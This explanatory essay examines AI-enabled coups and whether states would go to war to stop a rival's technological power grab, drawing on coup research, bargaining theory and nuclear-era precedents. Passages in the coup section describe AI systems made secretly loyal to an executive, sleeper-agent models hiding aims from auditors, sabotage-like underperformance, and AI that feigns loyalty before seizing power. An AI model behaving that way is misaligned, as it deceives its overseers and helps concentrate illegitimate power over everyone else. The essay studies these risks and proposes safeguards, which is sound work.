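# How states, publics, religious groups and companies might react to a technological seizure of power, and whether the reaction would lead to war

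## What is a technological power grab, and why would others fear it?

A technological power grab is an attempt by a small group to seize lasting control of a state, or of the whole world, through a technology that others lack. Nobody has carried one out. Most people who write about the possibility have artificial intelligence in mind, partly because AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpaying workers that every ruler so far has needed. AI might also give one project a lead very quickly, because AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI. If that feedback loop sped up enough, one project could reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) well before anybody else.

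Who would resist a technological power grab depends a good deal on who attempts it. If leaders capture their own state, the first to lose are their fellow citizens, including judges, legislators and officers, and foreign governments may decide that it is none of their business. If a state uses its technological lead against other states, it faces opponents with armies and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. If a company or faction acts outside any state, its first opponent would probably be the government of the country where its data centres are, which can send in the police and cut off the electricity. All of this is inference, since there is no real case to study.

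Outsiders may also misjudge which of these they are watching. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign ministry that thinks this way would respond to a company's breakthrough as if the company's government had made it.

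### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, nearly all of them outside established democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups usually work. Few soldiers want a bloodbath, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they try to seize the radio station. A tenth of the army can be enough if the soldiers in the other nine tenths do not know that they all oppose the coup.

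The country still has to function afterwards, though. In Ghana, a military government faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it eventually handed power back. A head of state who removes the checks on his own office, as happened over many years in Venezuela, needs helpers for even longer and has to give them an ideology or justification to rally behind.

Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In this report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what AI would change about seizing power. They define an AI-enabled coup, roughly, as a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters, and they describe several ways one could happen.

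One route to a technological power grab begins with ordinary automation. Armies and ministries replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and somebody has to decide whom the new systems obey. A head of state can argue that they should obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. Suppose the developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. This gap might go unnoticed until he gives an illegal order, and by then the robots will have replaced the soldiers who might have refused it.

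An AI system's loyalty can also be hidden. A chief executive who has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, until one of them designs software for the army. The army's auditors may find nothing, particularly if their own AI is weaker than the company's. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that detection will improve too.

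Exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities would be dangerous even in a country whose army had no robots. AI companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. A small group of executives or officials could then command abilities that nobody else had. Forethought roughly estimates that by 2030, if AI is as efficient as the human brain, a single project could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The group could use this workforce to break into other people's military systems, build weapons in secret, or out-plan its opponents in a conventional political struggle.

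These routes reinforce each other. Openly obedient systems can be used to plant hidden loyalties in other models, and hidden loyalties can make a model perform badly for everyone except the people it secretly serves. The group also doesn't need to control the whole army. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, which applies Singh's reasoning about officers to AI systems.

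The argument assumes AI capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, and deployment choices that people could still make differently. Its most important step seems to be the full replacement of people by AI. As long as soldiers, engineers and power-station crews are human, they can stop cooperating, as Ghanaians did. If that is right, resistance at home is possible only until they are replaced, which may happen before most people have noticed anything. Forethought's main remedies are rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, military AI from several independent suppliers, and shared access to the strongest models.

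### From one country to the world

A coup in a large country would leave every other government standing. Forethought worries that this might not last, because whoever captured the country with the best AI would inherit whatever dominance that AI conferred. The extreme case is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. Keeping the position matters as much as gaining it. The United States, for example, had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945 but lost it in 1949.

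Why might an AI lead last when that one did not? MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point to the shape of growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country one year behind stays behind by the same ratio for ever. If growth itself keeps accelerating, the ratio widens even though both countries are on the same path. Take a curve on which capability at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), so that it shoots upwards as *t* nears some date *T*. A leader with a one-year head start is then ahead by a factor of (*T* − *t* + 1)/(*T* − *t*):

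| Time left before *T* | Leader's capability relative to a follower one year behind |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 1 month | 13 times |

No real economy could follow such a curve to its end. The example only shows how a modest lead could become a huge one even if the follower made no mistakes. The leader would then have to turn its lead into force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists ways that believers in such an advantage expect this to happen, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

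There are good reasons to doubt that a technological lead would be decisive. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, since the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to below a disastrous level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems but fail against one whose systems are only slightly behind. Rivals may well stay close by stealing the leader's technology. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level withstands the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies were generally thought to reach level two or three.

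### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

States often lose influence to rivals, but a permanent loss is much more frightening because of what the winner might do with its power. The worst precedent is totalitarian rule, which tries to control all of social life and permits no independent centre of power. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), attributes over 100 million civilian deaths to such governments in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to retain power and used most of it to remake human behaviour. Since people do not want to be remade, the rulers had to carry out their threats on a massive scale.

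A group with a decisive advantage would not have to rule like this, and might leave most people alone. But outsiders could hardly be sure of that in advance, and afterwards it would be too late to object.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent in them or just luck. In a preview of his chapter for Econlib (2005), he notes that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed their grip after Stalin and Mao died. In his view, they relaxed because a regime that wants to outlive its founder needs successors who still believe in it. Successors who see how people live in freer countries stop believing, but if the regime seals them off, the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. So totalitarian rule was limited by succession and by outsiders, who could conquer the regime or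 show that people lived better elsewhere.

Technology might remove the first limit. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists longer lifespans for dictators, closer surveillance and the engineering of behaviour among Caplan's worries. A later 80,000 Hours article suggests that a dictator could hand the army and the police to an AI system that went on pursuing his goals after his death, with error correction to keep those goals from changing. World government could remove the second limit, because it would leave no outsiders. Caplan especially worries that people will accept a world government out of fear of some other catastrophe.

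His evidence is a handful of regimes, and one of them, North Korea, fits his argument badly. The Kim family has ruled it for more than 75 years, through two successions, beside a much richer and freer neighbour. Still, its isolation has left it poor, roughly as the dilemma predicts, and it has never been in a position to dominate other countries.

Caplan guessed, in a figure he quoted on Econlib (2008), that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours put the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. The figures cover different periods, and both are guesswork. The 80,000 Hours estimate gives a dictator who had the technical means, and tried to entrench himself for good, a 5% chance of succeeding. They set that chance so low partly because they expect the rest of the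 world to resist, so their overall estimate depends on an assumption about how others would react.

### Domination by people and loss of control to machines

Some people who say they fear an AI takeover expect a government, company or clique to use AI to dominate everyone else. Others expect the AI itself to escape human control, so that nobody who started it ends up in charge. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed "autonomy risks" separately from "misuse for seizing power" in a January 2026 essay, Gizmodo reported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war as old dangers of arms races, and loss of control to far more intelligent machines as a new one.

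The two fears call for different responses. A government that fears only domination could protect itself by developing the technology first. Failing that, it could accept a share in the project or a believable promise from the leader. None of this helps a government that fears loss of control. A second project would add to the danger, and the good intentions of the people in charge offer no protection if they lose control. Loss of control threatens the group's own staff and citizens as much as its enemies, so more people might oppose the project.

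Both fears could come true in the same coup. Forethought describes a coup leader who relies on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. He might hold power for a while before the systems took it from him.

### Reactions follow belief

A rival cannot see inside a laboratory, so it acts on what it believes is happening there. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary of the United States would be beyond reassurance only if it were certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. The adversary might attack even if all three beliefs were false. Denials would do little to stop it because of the commitment problem: a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

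False beliefs about enemy weapons are common. American officials overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to an atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s they feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. AI seems likely to produce more such errors. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

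Policymakers could also underestimate the threat. The same authors think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they have experience of it. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also mean that nobody resisted a real power grab until very late.

In 2022 the researcher Haydn Belfield considered how an actor could respond to highly convincing evidence that a rival will probably (above 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. He saw three options. The actor can acquiesce. It can seek an agreement beforehand on safety tests and on the purposes the AI may serve, which requires some way to check that the rival keeps its word. Or it can threaten coercion, starting with sanctions and moving through spying and sabotage to military strikes. Belfield thought an agreement might be the least bad option, but doubted that anyone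 could make the promises credible enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic, and expect states in a race to consider both sabotage and physical attack to avoid subservience.

Belfield found several cases of great powers acquiescing to a loss of power or a rival's advance, although acquiescence seems their least plausible response and he expected it mainly from smaller countries. The Soviet Union accepted its own end between 1989 and 1991 without a major war. Britain, France and the Netherlands gave up their empires, in many places without a large war, though France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria. Britain let the United States take over as the leading power. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was acquiring the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union did not go to war over American research into missile defence, perhaps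 because the defences did not work.

These cases show that states sometimes accept enormous losses of power. They are weaker evidence about how states would react to a power grab, because the losers kept so much and none of them believed it was handing someone permanent control over its future. Britain gave way to a democratic ally, Russia came out of the Soviet collapse with a nuclear arsenal, and the United States remained at least as strong as the rival it chose not to attack.

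## Why might a state fight now rather than accept a rival's coming dominance?

War harms even the winner, so a state that fears a rival's growing power should look for a deal. The rival should want one too, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why such deals sometimes fail.

In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the total, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The costlier the war, the wider this bargaining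 range. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why a state that expects to gain from it can't get most of that gain without fighting.

Some prizes seem impossible to split, and control over a superintelligence might be one. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could in principle draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the state that lost the draw could still fight.

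### Secrets and bluffs

Deals can fail because leaders know things about their own armies and resolve that the other side does not. If two states are each sure of winning a $100 prize, and each expects to keep $80 of it after the costs of war, no division of the prize will satisfy both. They can't settle the disagreement by telling each other how strong they are, because a weak state has reason to claim that it is strong. Revealing the truth can also put a state at a disadvantage. In 1904, Japan could not show Russia how it planned to win a war without making the plan less likely to work. Fearon concludes that states sometimes have to risk war to be believed.

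AI laboratories have plenty of secrets of this kind. Sarah Kreps focuses on them in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may miscalculate. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

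Powell doubts that perfect spying would prevent war, because some opponents would fight even if they knew everything about each other. Wars between them need an explanation other than secrecy. His best example is Britain before the Second World War. In 1938, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him.

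### Promises that a stronger state would break

The other explanation is the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand the most that the declining state would concede without fighting. Both sides know this in advance, and no court or police force could hold the rising state to a promise to ask for less. If the declining state expects to lose enough power, compared with the damage a war would do to it, it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

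A state may attack a rising rival because, as Fearon writes, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken and the attacker doesn't expect to be invaded later. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but probably wasn't enough to cause one by itself.

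Powell shows why the speed of the shift matters. A rising state can offer concessions to keep the peace, but it can give up no more today than there is to divide today, while the declining state stands to lose something in every later year. If power shifts slowly, each year's concession can make up for that year's loss, but if it shifts suddenly, no concession is large enough. If war would destroy a share *w* of what the two states are fighting over, and both care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when its chance of losing a war is about to rise by more than *w*/(1 − *w*). If war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

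An AI lead that widened as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be about as sudden as shifts of power get. This is a problem for Kreps's idea that a faster race might be safer. Speed could make it clearer what each state has, but it would also make the shift more abrupt, and in Powell's model abrupt shifts lead states to fight even when they have complete information.

Concessions can make things worse when a state gives up a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A government asked to give up its advanced chips in return for peace would have the same worry.

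Powell describes two more ways for a war to start that seem relevant to AI. A state may attack because guarding against a rival indefinitely would take more resources than a single attempt to remove the threat. Or factions inside a state may be unable to hold each other to agreements, which can lead to a foreign war that would not have happened if the state had acted as a single person. A technological power grab could create this second problem, because a government might promise restraint and then lose control of its AI to a faction that never made that promise.

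None of this makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is a bit like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A worked example

In the example below, a state expects a rival to overtake it and must either fight now or wait. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Keeping everything it now controls is worth 1 to the state, and complete subjection, in which the rival takes all of it, is worth 0.

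- *p* is the state's chance of winning a war now.
- *c* is what a war would cost it, on the same scale.
- *q* is its chance of winning a war after the shift in power.
- *d*, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to everything that comes after the shift. The time before the shift gets the remaining weight, 1 − *d*.

The state fights if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *q* − *c*)

The left side is the value of a war now, and the right side is the value of waiting. A state that waits keeps everything until the shift comes, which is worth 1 − *d*. After that, the rival leaves it no more than it could win by fighting, *q* − *c*. If that is less than zero, the state gives in without a fight and gets 0.

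Let *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, so that a state evenly matched with its rival now will soon have little chance of winning. The third row of the table is for a state that expects the rival to destroy it after the shift. It replaces the last term with −*d* × *L*, where *L* is how much worse destruction is than subjection.

| Situation | Fighting now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary war, *c* = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Fight |
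| Near-nuclear war, *c* = 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Near-nuclear war, *c* = 0.9, destruction expected, *L* = 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | Fight |

In the first row, the state fights as long as its losses from the war are below 0.4. It would stay at peace if it could count on keeping a bit more than 22% of what it has, because waiting would then be worth more than 0.3. The rival would surely prefer to leave it that much rather than fight an even war, but the state has no reason to believe such an offer unless the rival can make it credible.

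The state in the first row also has to be fairly sure that the shift will happen. If it expects to keep everything without the shift, it should attack only when it puts the chance of the shift above about 78%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a prediction about a rival's AI research.

With near-nuclear costs, the state fights only if it fears something worse than subjection. *L* must exceed about 0.56, which means that the gap between subjection and destruction must be a little more than half the gap between freedom and subjection. Many leaders might see it that way. But this threshold assumes that the state has an even chance of winning a near-nuclear war, which is optimistic. If nobody can win such a war (*p* = 0), *L* must exceed about 1.1. The same threshold applies if *p* stays at 0.5 but the state sees only an even chance that the rival will destroy it, and expects subjection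 otherwise.

The model's biggest omission is probably what happens after a war, since it assumes that fighting settles the matter for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the whole theory for not specifying how fighting solves the commitment problem. Conquest might solve it, but bombing a data centre leaves the rival with its engineers, their knowledge and a new grievance, so the attacker might face the same choice again a few years later. The model also has only two players and two options. A real state could steal the technology, sabotage the project or look for allies, and its leaders might disagree about what to do.

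### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

The state in the example starts a preventive war, meaning it fights now because it fears being weaker later, although no attack on it is imminent. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the enemy is about to. Fearon compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both would rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

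Suppose two sides are dividing the $100, and whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time. Striking first is then worth $60 to either side, after the $20 cost. Each side needs at least $60 to leave the other alone, which adds up to $120, so no split of the $100 would keep the peace. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has ever caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason like the gunslingers. He thinks a smaller advantage makes other disputes harder to settle, because it narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep.

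Powell treats both preventive and pre-emptive war as results of a sudden shift in power. A state that waits in a crisis gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and its own odds worsen at that moment. AI could lead to either kind of war. The preventive motive might appear years before anybody has a superintelligence, as soon as a project seems likely to build one. The pre-emptive motive would arise later, in a crisis where one side feared that the other's AI was about to disable its forces.

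Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal under international law, whereas a preventive one usually is not. A government that bombed a foreign AI project would therefore have a good reason to call its attack pre-emptive, whether or not it was.

### When would leaders attack an AI project?

The fullest application of this theory to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND. They examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged its probability to be low in absolute terms. Clark quotes them in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, as saying that the risk depends on four things: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems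 inevitable anyway.

They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark takes this to mean that a slow spread of AI through the economy and the army would make an attack less likely, because states that were behind would feel they had time to catch up. Fearon, who returned to the subject in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the shift in power between nuclear states would be large, since a country without AGI could still destroy some of its enemy's cities. He sees no case for a pre-emptive attack. Mueller's answer, in effect, is that leaders who misjudged the shift could start a war anyway.

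It is doubtful that the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, could successfully attack the other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker's intelligence about the other side's progress would probably also be too unreliable to justify a war. Burdette and Demelash propose making attacks harder still by spreading AGI development across hardened, redundant data centres. A project that depended on a single enormous site would be a much more tempting target.

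An open attack could lead to nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI targets require very little investment, so there is little reason not to try them, even if they will probably fail. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect covert attacks, such as hacking and sabotage, than missile strikes, though either could escalate.

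The last of the four is how leaders expect the rival to behave once it is strong. They might foresee war or endless extortion. These expectations differ between governments, so the same data centre can frighten one and not another. Britain presumably worries little about American data centres, although the United States could do it a great deal of harm.

Leaders would choose a major war only if they held several beliefs at once, which seems to be the best argument for thinking such a war unlikely. They would have to believe that AGI will put them permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that force can prevent this without setting off a general war that destroys them anyway. In that case, Burdette and Demelash write, "they might roll the iron dice". But these beliefs tend to arise together. A leader who comes to expect explosive growth from AI will probably also expect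 it to be fast and its effects to last, so several of the conditions could be met within weeks of one alarming briefing.

Mueller suggests another reason China might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and then to steal what they can and put the technology to use faster than the Americans do. Bombing the laboratories would undermine that strategy. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a private company's AGI.

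Rendall and colleagues are less reassured, because the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war that was only partly about AI might break out there.

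Burdette and Demelash also found that a state that has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly is more likely to launch a preventive attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. They kept this finding in the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This is plausibly because a state with AGI would already know how valuable it was and might have better weapons. In the worked example, it would have a higher *p* and a lower *c* than the state that is falling behind. If so, after a technological power grab, the group that had seized power might launch the first large attack, against whoever was closest to catching up.

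### The Manhattan trap

The usual argument for racing to superintelligence is that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so that the United States must get there before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and ask what a well-informed rival would then do. If superintelligence can defeat any army and neutralise a nuclear arsenal, an American project threatens the survival of China and Russia, and they have the same reason to stop it that the United States has to build it. (Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", but on the definitions above it would be preventive.)

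Short of all-out war, the rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that both sides would want to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the research. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States, whose rivals will keep pace if it can't keep spies out and will have more reason to attack if it can. Tight security would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to attack.

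They see three ways in which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and find fault with each. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it has no need to race against them. The country might hide its progress, but this seems unlikely to work given the energy, chips and researchers that such a project would need. Or its rivals might think they have a good enough chance of winning, but then the race is very close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

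This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks both that racing is safe and that superintelligence is decisive, but it is weaker as a prediction. The rival would have to attack before the superintelligence exists, while American nuclear weapons still work, so the case for attacking depends on the hope of keeping the war limited. In the worked example, the cost of war is 0.2 if it stays limited and 0.9 if it does not. The rival must also believe that superintelligence is decisive, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it.

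Katzke and Futerman argue that both sides would be better off holding back. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to one in three. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

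RAND's game model of the race suggests that incentives will favour faster development until states can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. In both models, states need some way to assure each other. The models differ on how tempting it is to race in the meantime, and neither can settle that because it depends on how much the players value victory.

A group that wants power for its own sake might value victory more than anything it could get from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument addresses governments that race because they fear losing. It gives a would-be ruler of the world much less reason to stop, and he would have strong reason to hurry if his rivals had not yet noticed what he was doing.

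## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival before it could build nuclear weapons, and they have usually chosen not to. When they did attack, the target was nearly always a weaker country without nuclear weapons, and the attack usually delayed the programme without ending it. The case that theorists of preventive war cite most often predates the atomic bomb.

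### Germany in 1914

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects to decline steeply and attacks while it is still ahead. He adds that if there are several great powers, the declining state has to be much stronger than any one of the others, because it may end up fighting all of them.

Copeland's best-known example is Germany in 1914. Germany probably had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people, was building railways towards the German border and planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him that spring to prepare a preventive war while Germany still had a chance of winning. Many historians accept that fear of Russia's growing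 power mattered. Copeland goes much further and thinks that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a continental war that July, preferred it even to a diplomatic victory, and manoeuvred to make Russia look like the aggressor.

Historians have disputed this on several grounds. Fritz Fischer also blamed Germany, but stressed its ambition to become a world power more than its fear of Russia. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among leaders in several capitals who misjudged each other. Others think Bethmann hoped that Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia while Russia stayed out. When he realised on the night of 29 July that Britain would probably fight, he sent telegrams urging Austria-Hungary to limit its attack. Copeland thinks those telegrams were a show for the British and the German public, which is possible but very hard to test.

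The timing also fits Copeland's argument poorly. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany would have had far better odds than in 1914, yet it did not attack. A defender of Copeland could reply that German leaders did not yet expect Russia to recover so fast. Even so, Fearon's view that fear of Russia's growing power was only part of the cause seems to fit the evidence better.

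### When nuclear powers held back

The United States had perhaps the best opportunity for a preventive war that any country has had. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, argued in a memorandum that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government proposed international control in 1946, but did not attack when the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

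One reason is that the monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. In the worked example above, this means *c* was high and *p* was uncertain.

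American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Calls for preventive war continued after the test. Truman's navy secretary called for one in a speech in August 1950. Truman disavowed the speech and told the country that such wars were for dictators.

China was a weaker opponent. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that President Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. His options included striking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action, but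 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. State Department analysts then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power very much. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

China tested its first nuclear bomb a month later, in October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the sites that worried them most might have missed the ones that enriched the uranium.

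By 1969 the Soviet Union was worried about China, which had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs. After deadly clashes on their border that March, the Soviet government seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react, and got no encouragement. China agreed to talks, but its leaders were so afraid of a surprise attack that most of them left Beijing in October. It is still unclear whether the Soviet Union was prepared to attack or was bluffing to get China to negotiate. The threat also helped push China towards the United States.

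### What made attacks more likely

These three cases might be unusual. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, took a more systematic approach and collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another country's nuclear infrastructure. (This is the same Sarah Kreps who later wrote about the race to AGI.) Fuhrmann's own survey continues the story to about 2012. He counts more than a dozen attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, only a handful of them outside a war that was already under way. Grouping his cases by attacker and target gives this picture:

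| | Target without nuclear weapons | Target with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 pairs: Allies–Germany, Iran–Iraq, Iraq–Iran, Israel–Iraq, United States and Britain–Iraq, Israel–Syria | 1 pair: Iraq–Israel |
| Plans or proposals only | 7 pairs: Egypt–Israel, India–Pakistan, Pakistan–India, Soviet Union–South Africa, United States–China, United States–North Korea, South Korea–North Korea | 3 pairs: United States–Soviet Union, Soviet Union–China, Libya–Israel |

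The table does not include Iran's later conflict with Israel and the United States. Some of the attacks it lists had little to do with preventive war. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets.

The best predictor of an attack seems to be a history of fighting between the two countries. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which rules out a slip in the computation but doesn't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Israel's behaviour fits the pattern well. It had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 and bombed its reactor, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Algeria may also have wanted the bomb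 and was not friendly to Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war.

Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was also undemocratic, even though several democracies wanted the bomb or built it. Fuhrmann suggests that autocrats seem more likely to threaten others or to use the bomb in a crisis. He may be right, but the democracies he lists include Britain, France and Australia, which were all allies of the United States. Those alliances might explain equally well why nobody attacked them.

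Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. They concluded that states will accept substantial harm if the threat seems serious enough. But in Fuhrmann's case histories, the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly for fear of condemnation, though Indira Gandhi had approved the plan and called it off only at the last minute. Both findings could be true if such risks sometimes stop leaders from carrying out a planned attack but do little to stop them from planning one.

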